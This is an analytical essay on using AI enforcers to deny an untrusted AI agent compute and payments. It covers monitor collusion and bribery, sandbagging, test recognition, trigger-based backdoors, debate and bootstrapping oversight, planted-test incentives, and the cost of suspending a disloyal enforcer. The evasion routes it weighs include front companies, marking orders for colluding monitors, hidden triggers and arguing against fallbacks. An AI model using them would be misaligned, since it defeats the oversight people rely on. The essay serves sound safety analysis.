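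A bigger problem for a denial regime is that he assumes the requester is honest. His monitors check whether a payment matches the records, and he points out that a payment that matches them but should never have been requested would pass every check. Larkfield's rental is that kind of order. Its papers are all genuine, so twelve honest monitors with three genuine sources would all approve it.

Counting sources could still help if they provided evidence about who controls Larkfield. The bank and the cloud provider would count as one source because both start from the same company registration and passport. Measurements of how the servers behave would be a second, and an in-person interview with the director might be a third. The regime would then require evidence from two of these sources before accepting a large order. Unlike an account number, none of them gives a definite answer. Zanolini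 expects his results to apply less clearly to matters of judgment, where honest monitors may disagree, and he did not test any such cases.

### Whether variety deters collusion

Zanolini's attacks fooled his monitors but did not turn any of them disloyal. A disloyal enforcer can approve the agent's request without a forged record. Using different enforcers makes it harder for the agent to corrupt all of them, but it also gives the agent more enforcers to try.

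In Zanolini's set of twelve, each model family reads all three sources. If one family were secretly loyal to the agent, its three monitors could satisfy the two-source rule by themselves. Suppose each family has a 1 percent chance of being disloyal, independently of the others. The chance that at least one of the four is disloyal is

1 − 0.99⁴ ≈ 3.9 percent.

A regime that used only one family would face a risk of 1 percent, so under this rule, buying from four suppliers instead of one would make corruption nearly four times as likely to succeed.

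A rule that requires approvals from two model families as well as two sources reverses this. The agent would then need at least two disloyal families, which has a chance of about 0.06 percent, or roughly a seventeenth of the risk with a single family. In Zanolini's data, such a rule blocked 5.2 percent of correct payments. An agent with one disloyal family could still get around it by forging a source, since the forgery would fool the other families' readers. He also measured a stricter rule that still works when one family is disloyal and one source is forged. It approved no frauds and blocked 20.6 percent of correct payments. These two percentages roughly indicate how many correct payments would be blocked to guard against disloyalty, though he measured them with honest monitors under attack.

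The calculation assumes that disloyalty arises in each family independently. Someone who can corrupt one supplier may be able to corrupt two, and a trait might spread if one supplier trains its model on another's output. If one in ten cases of disloyalty affected all four families at once, those cases alone would put the risk at 0.1 percent, more than the 0.06 percent from independent corruption.

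#### More informers

An enforcer that considers approving Larkfield in return for a share of its servers risks being exposed by the other enforcers that see the same order. If three of them each have a 20 percent chance of exposing the deal, the chance that at least one does is 1 − 0.8³, or about 49 percent. In the bribery model, that raises the expected penalty from 30 to 73, which is more than the bribe of 50. To be safe, the agent would also have to bribe the other enforcers to stay silent, even though it didn't need their approval.

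Variety deters corruption only if the other enforcers can recognize a corrupt approval. Enforcers with the same blind spots would think the approval was reasonable, because they would have approved the order too. The mistakes that language models share therefore make variety less effective at deterring corruption, as well as at catching errors. The enforcers who might report corruption also need separate evidence, because one that sees only the invoice can judge only whether the invoice looks fine.

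Some indirect evidence suggests that different models would be less inclined to protect each other. In one of the earlier experiments, models cared mainly about other models in their own family. Nearly all the agents that attacked Hugging Face were copies of one model. Neither case shows how an enforcer from one company would respond to a bribe that an enforcer from another had accepted.

*Beyond Single-Agent Safety* (Bisconti, Galisai and colleagues, 2025), a conceptual paper with no experiments, considers the same problem. It warns that AI supervisors resemble the agents they watch and can inherit those agents' biases, and that supervisors who begin to align their judgments may collude or fail together. The paper recommends different kinds of evidence, more than one way to observe the same behavior, and separate powers for different supervisors. One way to apply this would be to hide each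 enforcer's verdict from the others until all had decided. An enforcer could then not copy the majority, and a corrupt one could not check whether its partners had kept their side of a deal.

#### The cost of giving everyone a veto

A veto makes the best use of potential informers, because a single honest enforcer can stop the order without convincing anyone. But it gives a disloyal enforcer the same power. If each of four families has a 1 percent risk of being disloyal, there is a 3.9 percent chance that at least one of them could block any payment in the economy. That family could block the hospitals' payments until the regime agreed to let the agent through.

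A regime could set stricter rules for larger orders. It could require two sources for ordinary orders, where a high rate of false blocks would hurt millions of customers, and also require several model families for very large ones. An agent would pay the largest bribes for very large orders, which are few enough that people could review each refusal. Larkfield could then try to split its rental into many small orders, so the regime would have to add up the purchases of each customer and of customers with the same owner.

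## Whether weaker but trusted enforcers help

A regime that fears disloyal enforcers could use ones too weak to scheme, but the agent could fool those more easily. *What if we made AIs debate, compete with, or oversee each other?* asks whether AI monitors are both smart enough to understand all the tricks the monitored AIs might use and dumb enough that people need not worry about betrayal.

Whether a weak but loyal enforcer is safer than a strong one that may be disloyal can depend on how many approvals the agent needs. As an invented example, suppose a strong enforcer misses 1 percent of bad steps and has a 5 percent chance of being disloyal, in which case it approves everything. A weak enforcer is never disloyal but misses 30 percent of bad steps. If the agent needs one approval for a bad step, the strong enforcer is safer, because the agent has about a 6 percent chance of getting it from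 the strong enforcer and a 30 percent chance from the weak one. If the agent needs five approvals from the same enforcer, the weak one is safer, because the agent's chance of getting all five is about 5 percent with the strong enforcer but only 0.3⁵, or 0.24 percent, with the weak one.

The last figure again depends on the weak enforcer missing steps independently of one another. It would go back up to 30 percent if the enforcer missed every step of some plans and no step of others. So a weak enforcer is a good choice only if the agent's plan is likely to contain at least one step that the enforcer can recognize as forbidden.

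People also have to be right that the enforcer is weak. Carlsmith warns that an AI system might deliberately underperform on tests of its abilities, which researchers call sandbagging. Developers could predict from a system's size and training how well it should score, and investigate if it did much worse. An enforcer's abilities might also be uneven, so one that is bad at programming could still be very good at manipulation. A narrow system that can do little except read invoices would probably be the easiest to trust.

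### When checking is easier than doing

A weak enforcer can judge a much stronger agent if the right answer is hard to produce but easy to check. Digital signatures are the clearest case. A chip that needs permission to run can verify the signature on its permit in a fraction of a second. No publicly known method lets even a very capable agent forge that signature on today's computers without the secret key, so the agent would have to steal the key or find a flaw in the software.

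Mathematical proofs are a harder test, because a proof in ordinary language leaves room for judgment. In *Do We Need Frontier Models to Verify Mathematical Proofs?*, Naik, Shabadi and colleagues (2026) had six language models judge AI-written proofs that human experts had already graded, all for olympiad-level problems. Each model's score was the average of its success rates on correct and flawed proofs, so guessing would earn 50 percent. Qwen3.5-35B, a small open model, scored 76.6 percent, fairly close to the 87.7 percent scored by Gemini 3.1 Pro, a much larger model and the best of the six.

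Most of the gap came from flawed proofs, which the small models accepted 13.3 percentage points more often than the large ones did. The two groups differed by only 1.1 points in how often they rejected correct proofs. Sometimes a small model repeated the flawed step and agreed with it, and sometimes it invented a missing argument and approved the proof as though the argument had been there. An enforcer with the same habit might notice that something is missing from Larkfield's papers and supply an innocent explanation.

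Naik and colleagues got much better results from the same small models by changing how they prompted them to check proofs. One prompt told the model to repair a proof and then reject it if the repair was substantial. The final method ran twelve checks using eight different prompts and accepted a proof if it passed at least eight of the checks. This raised Qwen3.5-35B's score on one set of proofs from 75.5 to 85.2 percent. An owner might therefore improve a weak enforcer considerably without making it more capable. But the gain may not carry over to enforcement, because a proof shows every step and nobody had written these proofs to exploit the checking model's tendencies.

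A weak verifier can do more if two strong systems compete to convince it. Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras (2023) developed the theory in *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate*. In the simplest version, one system (a "prover") writes out every step of a computation, and a rival prover disputes one step. The verifier then checks only that step, even if the computation has a million steps. Some steps can be questions for a human, such as whether a director's account of his job is believable.

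This works only if an honest rival can find the wrong step. When both provers are extremely powerful, a dishonest one can quickly build an argument that an honest one would need exponentially more time to refute. Researchers call this the obfuscated argument problem. Larkfield's agent could try something similar by hiding its ownership in a chain of several thousand companies. One of the filings would be false, but critics might not find it before the order shipped.

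Proof can also require a lot of work from whoever has to provide it. *Efficient Scalable Oversight via Rewinding* (2026) tests a protocol in which the verifier restores the prover to an earlier state before each question, so the prover cannot fit its answer to the previous ones. For the largest computations in the test, checking took less work than doing the computation. But the prover had to do about 60 times as much work as the computation required. At that ratio, proving what Larkfield's 8,000 chips had computed would take as much work as 480,000 chips could do in the same time. The experiment was a proof of concept on toy circuits, so the ratio may fall, but for now it is a serious obstacle to the proposal that AI companies back their usage reports with cryptographic proof.

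### Counting chips and measuring power

Resources have an advantage over arguments, which is that they add up. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which inspects civilian nuclear plants, relies on this to detect missing uranium and plutonium. For each period, it compares what a plant should have with what it does have:

opening stock + receipts − shipments − closing stock = material unaccounted for.

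The same calculation works for chips. If a data center starts a quarter with 100,000 chips, receives 5,000, ships out 2,000 and ends with 102,200, then 800 are missing, which is the number Larkfield wants to install in Malaysia. A very simple program can do this calculation, and no explanation from the agent will change the result.

Chips come in whole numbers, so a careful count has almost no error unless someone has replaced missing chips with dummies. Inspectors can guard against that by testing a random sample of servers. If 100 of a data center's 12,500 servers were dummies, inspectors who tested 373 servers would have a 95 percent chance of finding at least one dummy.

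Materials that have to be weighed or metered are harder to account for, because the balance never comes out at exactly zero. Measurement error then determines how much someone can steal without anyone noticing. Let *σ* be the standard deviation of the error in the balance. If inspectors will tolerate a false alarm in 5 percent of periods, they have to ignore any discrepancy below about 1.65*σ*. To have a 95 percent chance of noticing a diversion, they then need it to be at least

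3.3 × *σ*.

For a plant that separates plutonium from spent fuel, the IAEA expects a measurement error of about 1 percent. A large plant might handle 8,000 kilograms a year, so the error (*σ*) would be 80 kilograms. Inspectors could then reliably detect a diversion from the annual balance only if it were at least about 260 kilograms. The IAEA treats 8 kilograms as roughly enough for a bomb, which is one reason inspectors also use cameras and seals.

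Electricity in a data center behaves like plutonium in this respect. The dishonest enforcer in the earlier example lists 1,000 of its 100,000 chips as under repair and runs them for itself. According to Nvidia's specifications, the version of the H100 used in eight-chip servers draws at most 700 watts, so 100,000 of them draw up to 70 megawatts, of which the stolen 1,000 account for 0.7 megawatts. Fans, processors and cooling raise both figures in roughly the same proportion. An inspector could take the power reading at the grid connection and subtract what the declared work should have used. The table shows how well this would work with different errors in the balance.

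| Error in the balance (*σ*) | The same error in chips | Smallest diversion that inspectors would reliably see | Chance of noticing 1,000 stolen chips |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 2,000 | 6,600 chips | 13% |
| 1% | 1,000 | 3,300 chips | 26% |
| 0.3% | 300 | 990 chips | 95% |
| 0.1% | 100 | 330 chips | Over 99% |

These error rates are assumptions, and the error in a real balance could easily exceed 1 percent. A chip's power draw depends on how hard it works, so the inspector needs to know what the declared customers were doing. If that information comes from the enforcer's own log, the enforcer can exaggerate their activity until it accounts for all the power used.

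More meters would let the operator detect smaller diversions. If the operator divided the building into 100 zones of 1,000 chips, each with its own meter and a 1 percent error, the error in each zone would be 10 chips. Independent errors partly cancel, so the error for the whole building would be √100 × 10, or 100 chips. The smallest detectable diversion would then fall from 3,300 chips to 330. But if all the meters came from one manufacturer and shared a calibration fault, their errors would not cancel, and the extra meters would add very little.

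This kind of accounting catches undeclared use, but it would miss Larkfield's rental. Larkfield declares and pays for every chip it uses, so the accounts would balance.

### Fixed rules

A meter or a fixed program cannot be too trusting, because it does not interpret anything. It is therefore a better enforcer than a language model wherever people can say exactly what it should compare. In *The Oversight Gap* (2026), a check of about 20 lines of code achieved the best possible score on a task where nine language models did only somewhat better than guessing. The models did far better once the researchers told them what to compare, so most of the shortfall did not come from a lack of ability. Persuasive text also did not affect the rule engine that Zanolini added to his payment monitors.

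A fixed rule still covers only what its writers thought of, as TD Bank's Zelle rules showed, and it depends on the accuracy of the records it is applied to. Rules and meters therefore belong at control points where the agent cannot create or change the records, such as an electricity meter in a sealed box. They are much less useful for checking what a customer says about itself.

### A purchase that a weak enforcer cannot understand

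Suppose Larkfield buys a small company that writes calibration software for electricity meters. The price is fair, the owners want to retire, and the business plan describes a growing market. A year later, another of the agent's companies wins a maintenance contract at a large data center. A weak enforcer would approve both deals, and a much stronger one might too. Together, the deals would let the agent make every meter there read 3 percent low, enough to hide the power use of about 3,000 of the data center's 100,000 chips.

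People can understand that plan once someone explains it, so they could write a rule against it, such as requiring a review of anyone who buys a meter company. Purchases that nobody could explain in advance are more dangerous. An agent might order an ordinary alloy because it had discovered a way to make chips with it that no human engineer knew. An enforcer that checked the order against a list of chipmaking materials would find no match. If the enforcer asked what the alloy was for, the agent could say bicycle frames, and could even make some to support the claim.

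This differs from checking a proof, where any flaw is on the page and a patient checker has a chance of finding it. Larkfield's order for the alloy contains no such flaw. To judge it, the enforcer would have to work out what the buyer could do with the material, which requires some of the knowledge that makes the agent dangerous.

A stronger system might be able to explain the danger in terms that the weak enforcer could check. Researchers have begun to measure how well this works.

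### How success falls as the gap grows

Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, set language models against each other in four games. In each game, a "Guard" tries to catch or stop a "Houdini". They gave every model one rating as a Guard and another as a Houdini, using the Elo system from chess. A Guard rated *E*_G beats a Houdini rated *E*_H with probability

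1 / (1 + 10^((*E*_H − *E*_G)/400)).

A Guard rated 400 points lower than its opponent wins about one game in eleven. The researchers measured general ability using ratings from Chatbot Arena, a website where people vote on which of two models gave the better answer. They then examined how skill in each game changed with general ability.

They used these trends to estimate the chance that oversight succeeds when the Houdini scores 400 points higher than the Guard in general capability. The estimates already assume that the overseers divide the gap into the best number of smaller steps.

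| Game | What the Guard has to do | As models became more capable | Estimated success at a 400-point gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mafia | Find the one hidden killer among six players | Both sides improved, Guards faster | 13.5% |
| Debate | Judge which of two debaters is right | Judges improved; debaters hardly did | 51.7% |
| Backdoor Code | Spot a hidden malicious function in a program | Houdinis improved faster | 10.0% |
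| Wargames | Stop an AI from escaping a fictional company | Guards improved; Houdinis hardly did | 9.4% |

Success fell further against stronger Houdinis. The Debate figure looks better than it is, because a judge guessing at random would be right half the time.

Backdoor Code is the closest of the four games to a denial regime, since the Guard has to find a hidden purpose in something that looks ordinary. It is also the game in which greater ability helped the attacker most. But smarter Houdinis did better because they were more likely to write backdoors that worked, not because they hid them better, and many of the backdoors would have been obvious to a human. The models were also playing roles the researchers had assigned. The percentages are therefore poor predictions for a real enforcer, but they do show that the effect of a capability gap depends heavily on the task. A regime should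 look for tasks on which enforcers gain more from added ability than attackers do.

#### Later experiments with critics and debaters

*Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) tested whether a strong critic could help a weak judge. A strong model proposed an answer to a programming or logic problem, a second copy of it acted as the critic and agreed or disagreed, and a weaker model judged whether the answer was right. The judge was significantly more accurate with the critic than with the proposer alone in three of the five pairs of models. In one of those three, the judge could solve only 12.5 percent of the logic puzzles by itself, while the model it was judging could solve 62.5 percent.

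In the three successful pairs, adding a critic made judges approve wrong answers 7 to 10 percentage points less often, while they rejected right answers about as often as before. The critic had to be better than the judge at recognizing wrong answers, and the judge had to check the critic's claims for itself. In the other two pairs, judges did far less checking once a critic had spoken, and summarized its objection as if it were testimony. One critique was about as useful as a longer exchange, which would keep costs down. Elasky and colleagues caution that five pairs are too few to establish a general rule, and that all their tasks had answers a program could verify.

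An enforcer would benefit most from a critic whose claims it could check. "The director has never met his employer" gives the enforcer something to investigate, while "Larkfield is a front" would not help much. For the alloy, the critic would need to turn an unknown manufacturing process into a small experiment people could run. The critic might also be untrusted, and Engels and colleagues note that advanced debaters might cooperate to deceive the judge.

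People may benefit from debate more than weak AI systems do. In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) asked judges to choose between two statements about an unfamiliar scientific or technological subject, before and after reading a debate between two copies of Claude Opus 4.5. They arranged for about half the judges to start with a mistaken general belief about the subject. Human accuracy rose from 41.3 to 57.6 percent after the debate, but it did not improve when a single AI adviser argued for one answer.

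Results for AI judges were mixed. In one set-up, GPT-5.2's accuracy rose from 84.9 to 90.4 percent, while Claude Sonnet 4's fell from 85.3 to 79.0 percent, though the fall could be due to chance. Adding more AI judges did not significantly improve group accuracy. A weighted vote among human judges raised accuracy from 45.8 to 65.3 percent, the best result for people in the experiment. A panel that decided orders like Larkfield's with that accuracy would still get about one case in three wrong.

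Little of this research has reached practical use. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) says there is no documented case of a leading AI company using such oversight methods in production. A separate line of research covers control protocols, which are meant to make AI systems safe to use even if the systems try to subvert the protocols.

### Letting each generation check the next

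A regime might avoid the widest capability gaps by moving to stronger enforcers in small steps. Carlsmith calls this bootstrapping in *Giving AIs safe motivations*. People start with the most capable AI system whose work they trust and use it to evaluate a slightly more capable one. If the new system passes, it helps to evaluate its own successor. The later systems are strong enough to scheme, so people can no longer base their trust on a system's weakness and rely instead on having checked its goals.

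Each evaluator is weaker than the system it evaluates, so it needs an advantage to compensate. Checking may be easier than doing, as with proofs. People can also run many copies of the evaluator, give it more time, or divide the task into smaller pieces. Carlsmith doubts that these methods would make up for a large gap in ability, and wonders whether a huge team of ordinary online workers could ever evaluate research in string theory. Using many copies also carries a risk for a denial regime. A single copy of a model may be too weak to scheme, but a thousand communicating copies might need a separate assessment, since the agents that attacked Hugging Face achieved together what each could hardly have done alone.

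The model by Engels and colleagues shows when small steps pay off. Let *D* be the total gap in general ability, *n* the number of steps, and *A* the Guard's advantage when both sides are equally capable, with *D* and *A* in Elo points. If greater ability helps both sides equally, the chance that every step succeeds is

[1 / (1 + 10^((*D*/*n* − *A*)/400))]^*n*.

With a gap of 1,000 points and an advantage of 700, a single large step succeeds 15 percent of the time, while six smaller steps all succeed 76 percent of the time. Without any advantage, the single step succeeds only 0.3 percent of the time, and dividing it slightly lowers the chance of success. Bootstrapping therefore cannot fix a kind of check that favors the attacker. If enforcers were naturally worse at recognizing fronts than agents were at building them, more generations of enforcers would not solve the problem.

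Even the favorable case fails about one time in four, and one undetected failure can ruin every later step. If the fourth generation is disloyal, it will help judge whether the fifth is trustworthy, and it can approve a successor that shares its goals and reject one that does not. From outside, later generations would seem to pass their checks just as the earlier ones had.

Such failures may also be hard to find. *Automated Alignment is Harder Than You Think* (2026) argues that when AI systems do safety research, training concentrates their mistakes where human reviewers are least likely to notice them. Reviewers can correct only the errors they see, so the others remain. Agreement among many copies of an evaluator would provide little reassurance, since the copies would tend to share blind spots.

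Some critics reject the whole approach. *Alignment bootstrapping is dangerous* objects that AI companies would be using an untried method on a problem they do not think they can solve themselves. *Why would AI companies use human-level AI to do alignment* argues that people who do not yet know how to align an AI system smarter than themselves cannot trust its work on alignment. These arguments suggest that people would have difficulty knowing whether a small step had succeeded, though neither shows that it must fail.

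Carlsmith accepts much of this. He says every leap to more dangerous situations is a new attempt with no room for mistakes, and he worries that people may not notice when their ability to evaluate starts to decline. But he thinks success at one leap provides real evidence about the method and a capable helper for the next. Some errors may also be harmless. An AI system that learned to cheat on tasks would not necessarily try to take over the world, but one that was faking good behavior would leave much less room for error.

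A regime could also keep its oldest enforcers in service to check the newest ones directly. A failure later in the chain would not affect the oldest enforcers, but they would face the full gap in ability between themselves and the newest. They would be most useful for checks that require little ability, such as comparing the newest enforcers' reports with meter readings.

Carlsmith points out that even occasional access to expensive but trusted superhuman labor would be a great advantage. A denial regime could reserve that labor for the few purchases that might let an agent run its own supply chain, and leave routine orders to cheaper enforcers.

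### Where weak enforcers are enough

Weak enforcers can do much of the work at every control point, but what is left for a stronger or better-trusted judge varies.

| Control point | What a weak enforcer can check | What it cannot judge |
|---|---|---|
| Payments | Names on a list, spending limits, account details | Whether a company with genuine papers is a front |
| Data centers | Number of chips, power use, whether a job has a valid permit | What the computation is for |
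| Chip shipments | Quantities and approximate location | Whether the stated user is the real one |
| Electricity supply | Consumption compared with declared equipment | Whom the equipment serves |
| Chips that need permits | Signature and expiry date | Whether a permit should be renewed |
| Chip factories | Whether the designer is on an approved list | Whether an unknown designer belongs on it |

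Chip factories suit weak enforcers best. They have few customers, so people can investigate each one and put it on an approved list, and a simple program can refuse everyone else. Payments suit weak enforcers worst, because banks serve millions of customers who pay for new purposes every day. Data centers fall in between, because a meter can reveal chips that an enforcer has stolen but cannot show that a paying customer is an untrusted agent.

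A weaker enforcer can limit the damage when a stronger one makes a bad decision. Suppose a fixed program lets no newly approved customer run more than 750 chips until people have interviewed its owners. If the stronger enforcer wrongly approved Larkfield, the company would get at most 18,000 chip-hours a day instead of 192,000. The agent could get around the limit by having eleven companies approved, because the fixed program could not detect that they all belonged to the same customer.

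## Checking, suspending and replacing the enforcers

A program that caps new customers at 750 chips is easy to inspect, but somebody still has to check that the stronger enforcer above it does its job. If another AI system does that, the regime needs a third system to check the second, and so on. People can end this chain only if they can tell when the last AI system is misleading them and can switch that system off without unacceptable consequences.

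### Whether the chain of monitors can end

Economists have long asked who should monitor the monitors in human organizations. Armen Alchian and Harold Demsetz suggested in 1972 that the monitor should keep whatever profit remains after paying everyone else, because a lazy monitor would then lose its own money. This incentive is little help to a denial regime, since a correct refusal earns nothing and a cloud provider that turns Larkfield away loses a $14.4 million order.

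Leonid Hurwicz discussed the problem of who checks the enforcers in his 2007 Nobel lecture, *But Who Will Guard the Guardians?* One way to avoid an endless chain of enforcers is to arrange them in a circle, so that A checks B, B checks C, and C checks A. Another is to end the chain with someone who enforces the rules out of conscience. For AI systems, that would mean an enforcer whose goals people had verified.

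A circle of enforcers, each checking the next, can work if each one can recognize misconduct by the next and gains something by reporting it. Suppose each of three enforcers has a 1 percent chance of being corrupt, independently of the others. A corrupt enforcer escapes only if the one checking it is also corrupt, and the chance of that happening anywhere in the circle is about 0.03 percent.

But everyone in a circle is both a checker and a suspect, so the members can agree not to report each other, without any need for bribes. Enforcers that run on the same model and can talk freely could easily reach such a pact. They might not even need to discuss it, since some models have shown favoritism toward their peers. A circle therefore suits enforcers from different makers that have few ways to communicate. Even then, it only produces accusations. If C reports A and A replies that C is malfunctioning,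 people still need a fact they can check for themselves to decide which is right.

David Rahman's *But Who Will Monitor the Monitor?* (2012) gives a way to get such facts. His basic example has a worker, a monitor and an owner who can't see what either of them does. The owner secretly tells the worker to slack off now and then, and pays the monitor for reports that match the secret instruction. A monitor who never looks and always reports that everything is fine will miss the planted lapses and lose money. The chain of monitoring ends with the owner, who doesn't have to watch anyone because she already knows the right answer in the cases she planted.

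The size of the reward depends on how often the owner does this. Suppose it costs an enforcer *c* to examine an order properly, supervisors plant a forbidden order with probability *μ*, and the enforcer gets *w* for each correct report. An enforcer that approves everything without looking is wrong only about the planted orders, so looking pays if

*μw* ≥ *c*.

If examining an order costs one cent in computing power and 1 percent of orders are planted, the reward has to be worth at least $1. If only one order in 10,000 is planted, the reward has to be worth at least $100. Planted violations can be very rare, as long as the reward rises in proportion.

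Rahman's scheme solves the problem of a monitor who doesn't bother to look. It assumes that the monitor wants the reward, cannot tell planted violations from real ones, and doesn't learn from the worker which are which. An AI enforcer may meet the first condition during training, when developers can reward it directly. The second is doubtful because capable models sometimes recognize that they are being tested. The third fails if the enforcer colludes with the agent. Supervisors control only the orders they plant, so the agent can mark its own orders for the enforcer to recognize.

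### What made auditors in Gujarat more honest

A large field experiment tested similar ideas on human auditors. In the Indian state of Gujarat, many polluting factories have to hire an outside auditor to measure their emissions and report to the state regulator. The factory used to choose and pay the auditor, so an auditor who reported a violation risked losing a client.

Esther Duflo, Michael Greenstone, Rohini Pande and Nicholas Ryan worked with the regulator to try another system in 2009 and 2010, and published the results in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (2013). They randomly chose 233 of 473 plants for the new system and left the rest under the old one. The new system assigned auditors to plants at random and paid them a fixed fee from a central fund. Independent engineers then repeated a random sample of the auditors' measurements. In the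 second year, auditors also earned more if their readings were close to the engineers'.

Auditors under the old system reported that only 7 percent of plants broke the limit on particulates, the soot and dust in smoke. The engineers' measurements showed that 59 percent did. Many of the auditors' readings fell just below the limit. Under the new system, auditors were about 80 percent less likely to report a violating plant as compliant. The plants responded by cutting pollution by an average of about 0.21 standard deviations.

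Some audit firms worked under both systems at the same time, and they reported more truthfully at the plants where the new rules applied. This suggests that the false readings were due more to the arrangement than to the auditors' character or competence. Because the experiment introduced most of the changes together, it can't show how much each contributed.

A denial regime could copy this design. Cloud providers would currently choose their own enforcers, and would have a commercial reason to prefer ones that approved large orders. A public body could instead assign enforcers to providers by lottery, pay their makers from a common fund, and send investigators to recheck a random sample of approvals. These incentives would mainly influence the companies that make enforcers, which want money, and would have much less effect on an enforcer with goals of its own. The rechecks would also be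 harder than in Gujarat, where an engineer could put an instrument in the chimney. For Larkfield, an investigator would have to interview the director and find out who really gives the orders.

*Who Audits the Auditors?*, a Strange Loop Canon blog post that uses Gujarat as an analogy, describes a test of an AI version of the problem. An "actor" model made a decision, such as certifying an AI system for release, and an "auditor" model judged whether the evidence met the rules. In most versions, the actor could reply before the auditor gave its final verdict. All 150 cases were borderline, in that the actor had some evidence but not enough.

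The auditor often noticed the gap immediately. But in 12 percent of cases, it first objected, then approved the decision after a reply that contained no new evidence. Usually the missing proof had become a caveat, such as a promise of follow-up testing. Reminding the auditor to stay independent and not to accept polished explanations as evidence reduced the rate to 4 percent. When the actor had no chance to reply, the auditor made no false approvals in 25 cases. The small sample limits that comparison, because an auditor that wrongly approved 11 percent of cases would still have about a 5 percent chance of making no mistakes in 25.

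The post proposes a rule for such exchanges. Once the auditor has said that a requirement is unproven, it may not approve the decision until it gets evidence on that point or explains why the requirement no longer matters. If an enforcer had asked who controls Larkfield, the company could not win approval with a friendly letter about its growth. The post concedes that the rule is very strict, since people often change their minds for good reasons after hearing the same facts explained better. I expect most businesses would find it maddening, but it seems reasonable for an order of 8,000 chips.

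### Verifying loyalty in a lasting institution

Incentives would matter less if people could verify directly that an enforcer was loyal. *AGI and Lock-in* (Lukas Finnveden, Jess Riedel and Carl Shulman, 2023) argues that this will probably become possible. The paper examines whether an institution run by AI systems could keep the same goals for millions of years. It assumes artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do every task at least as well and as cheaply as a human, and focuses on systems at roughly human level.

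An institution could test such a system in ways that nobody can test a person. It could copy the system and put the copies in thousands of simulated situations, including crises that gave them a chance to do serious harm. Testers as capable as the system could anticipate which clues might reveal a test and remove them. They could also check its internal computations for signs that it was trying to work out whether it was being tested, which would itself be suspicious. With good enough tools, they might directly change its beliefs so that it was sure nobody was watching, and see what it did.

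Systems may also change as they learn, so the institution would regularly reset them to a state it had already tested. For jobs that required long experience, the institution would have less experienced copies supervise the more experienced one. Those supervisors might not understand every decision, but they could block anything catastrophic. If a system's goals drifted at random, a majority vote among copies with slightly different histories would cancel out most of the errors.

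Much of this would suit an enforcer. A provider could restart its enforcer from the same tested copy every morning, which would erase any deal the enforcer had made with Larkfield the day before. But a loyalty trained into the tested copy would survive every restart, so the method depends on getting that copy right.

*AGI and Lock-in* also describes a kind of disloyalty that behavioral tests cannot find, drawing on an argument by Paul Christiano. Some inputs are easy to recognize but practically impossible for testers to produce, such as the two prime factors of an extremely large number, and a system could behave perfectly until it saw one of these inputs. Another example is a digital signature. The enforcer could verify the agent's signature on an order, but supervisors could not forge it, so their planted orders would not trigger the betrayal. The institution would have to supervise the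 enforcer whenever something unprecedented happened, or find the disloyalty by examining the model's internals. Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman think it more likely than not that an institution willing to pay for it could eventually build highly transparent systems, but they acknowledge significant uncertainty.

#### How much the institution would have to control

At the extreme, the institution could assign one loyal AI system to watch every person and every AI system that it did not trust. In 2022 it cost about $10 an hour to rent eight A100 chips, which can probably do at least as much computation as a human brain. At that price, giving each of Larkfield's thousand servers its own watcher for 30 days would cost $7.2 million, half as much as the rental. Computing power has become cheaper since 2022, and *AGI and Lock-in* expects AI to make such costs easier to afford.

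The institution would probably need much less than this. It would have to keep others from acquiring enough military power to threaten it and from leaving for parts of space beyond its reach. It might also have to restrict a few ideas or technologies. Some essential services could even run on systems that were not fully loyal, as long as they had some supervision or came from several suppliers that were unlikely to fail together. A denial regime might similarly concentrate its best-verified enforcers on chip factories and very large purchases.

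The strongest objection to applying this argument to a denial regime is that the institution starts with almost everything such a regime lacks. It has uncontested military and economic dominance and can make as many loyal AI systems as it wants. It also has time to study each system thoroughly, because no competitor is about to overtake it. Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman admit that a loyal system may not understand what a much more capable one is doing, and suggest that the institution might have to ban AI systems superior to its own. A regime that already faced a superintelligent agent would be too late to impose such a ban.

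They are also less sure about loyalty than about the rest of their argument. They know of no convincing objection to complete stability, but they can't rule out every way that an AI system's goals might drift. They don't say that such an institution would be good. The methods that kept enforcers loyal to a fair regime could also keep them loyal to a cruel one, and it might be impossible to replace that regime. Resetting and interrogating AI systems could be wrong in itself if those systems can suffer.

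### When nobody can afford to suspend an enforcer

Knowing that an enforcer is disloyal is useful only if people then remove it, which may be difficult if the same system also runs payments, balances the electricity grid or schedules freight. IT Brew's *Why an AI ‘kill switch’ is complicated* notes that shutting down a model could disrupt critical services, and that it is often unclear whether the supplier or the customer has the authority to do so.

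Authorities can be reluctant to punish a monitor that is hard to replace, as the large accounting firms illustrate. In 2002, US prosecutors indicted Arthur Andersen, the auditor of the failed energy company Enron, and the firm collapsed, leaving only four large accounting firms. Three years later, one of them, KPMG, admitted that it had sold fraudulent tax shelters. The Justice Department settled for $456 million and a deferred prosecution, and many observers thought this was partly because it feared leaving only three firms.

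The same reasoning applies to an enforcer that officials only suspect. If suspending it costs *C*, leaving a disloyal one in place costs *L*, and the chance that it is disloyal is *q*, then suspending it is worthwhile when

*q* > *C* / *L*.

The US economy produces roughly $80 billion of goods and services a day. Suppose, as an invented example, that suspending the main payment enforcer would halt half of that, that replacing it would take ten days, and that a disloyal enforcer would eventually do $1 trillion of damage. Suspension would cost $400 billion in lost output, so officials should suspend the enforcer only if they think it is at least 40 percent likely to be disloyal. A fallback would lower that threshold by reducing the lost output.

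| What runs while the enforcer is suspended | Output lost in ten days | Suspicion needed to justify suspension |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | $400 billion | 40% |
| Payments to and from a list of essential customers, half the total value | $200 billion | 20% |
| An older enforcer that can handle 90 percent of payments | $40 billion | 4% |
| A second enforcer that already shares the work and can handle 99 percent | $4 billion | 0.4% |

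Suspicion of a careful enforcer might never reach 40 percent. In the earlier example, where a corrupt enforcer could alter its own logs, suspicion was 14 percent after a clean year. That would justify a suspension if an older enforcer could take over, but not if payments would stop. An enforcer that could do this calculation would know how much misconduct it could risk. It would also have a reason to advise its owner that the fallback was a waste of money.

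In the bribery model, a penalty that officials will never impose does not deter anyone. A regime might believe it has a second check on its enforcers when it has only a threat that everyone knows officials won't carry out.

#### Carl Shulman on AI police and soldiers

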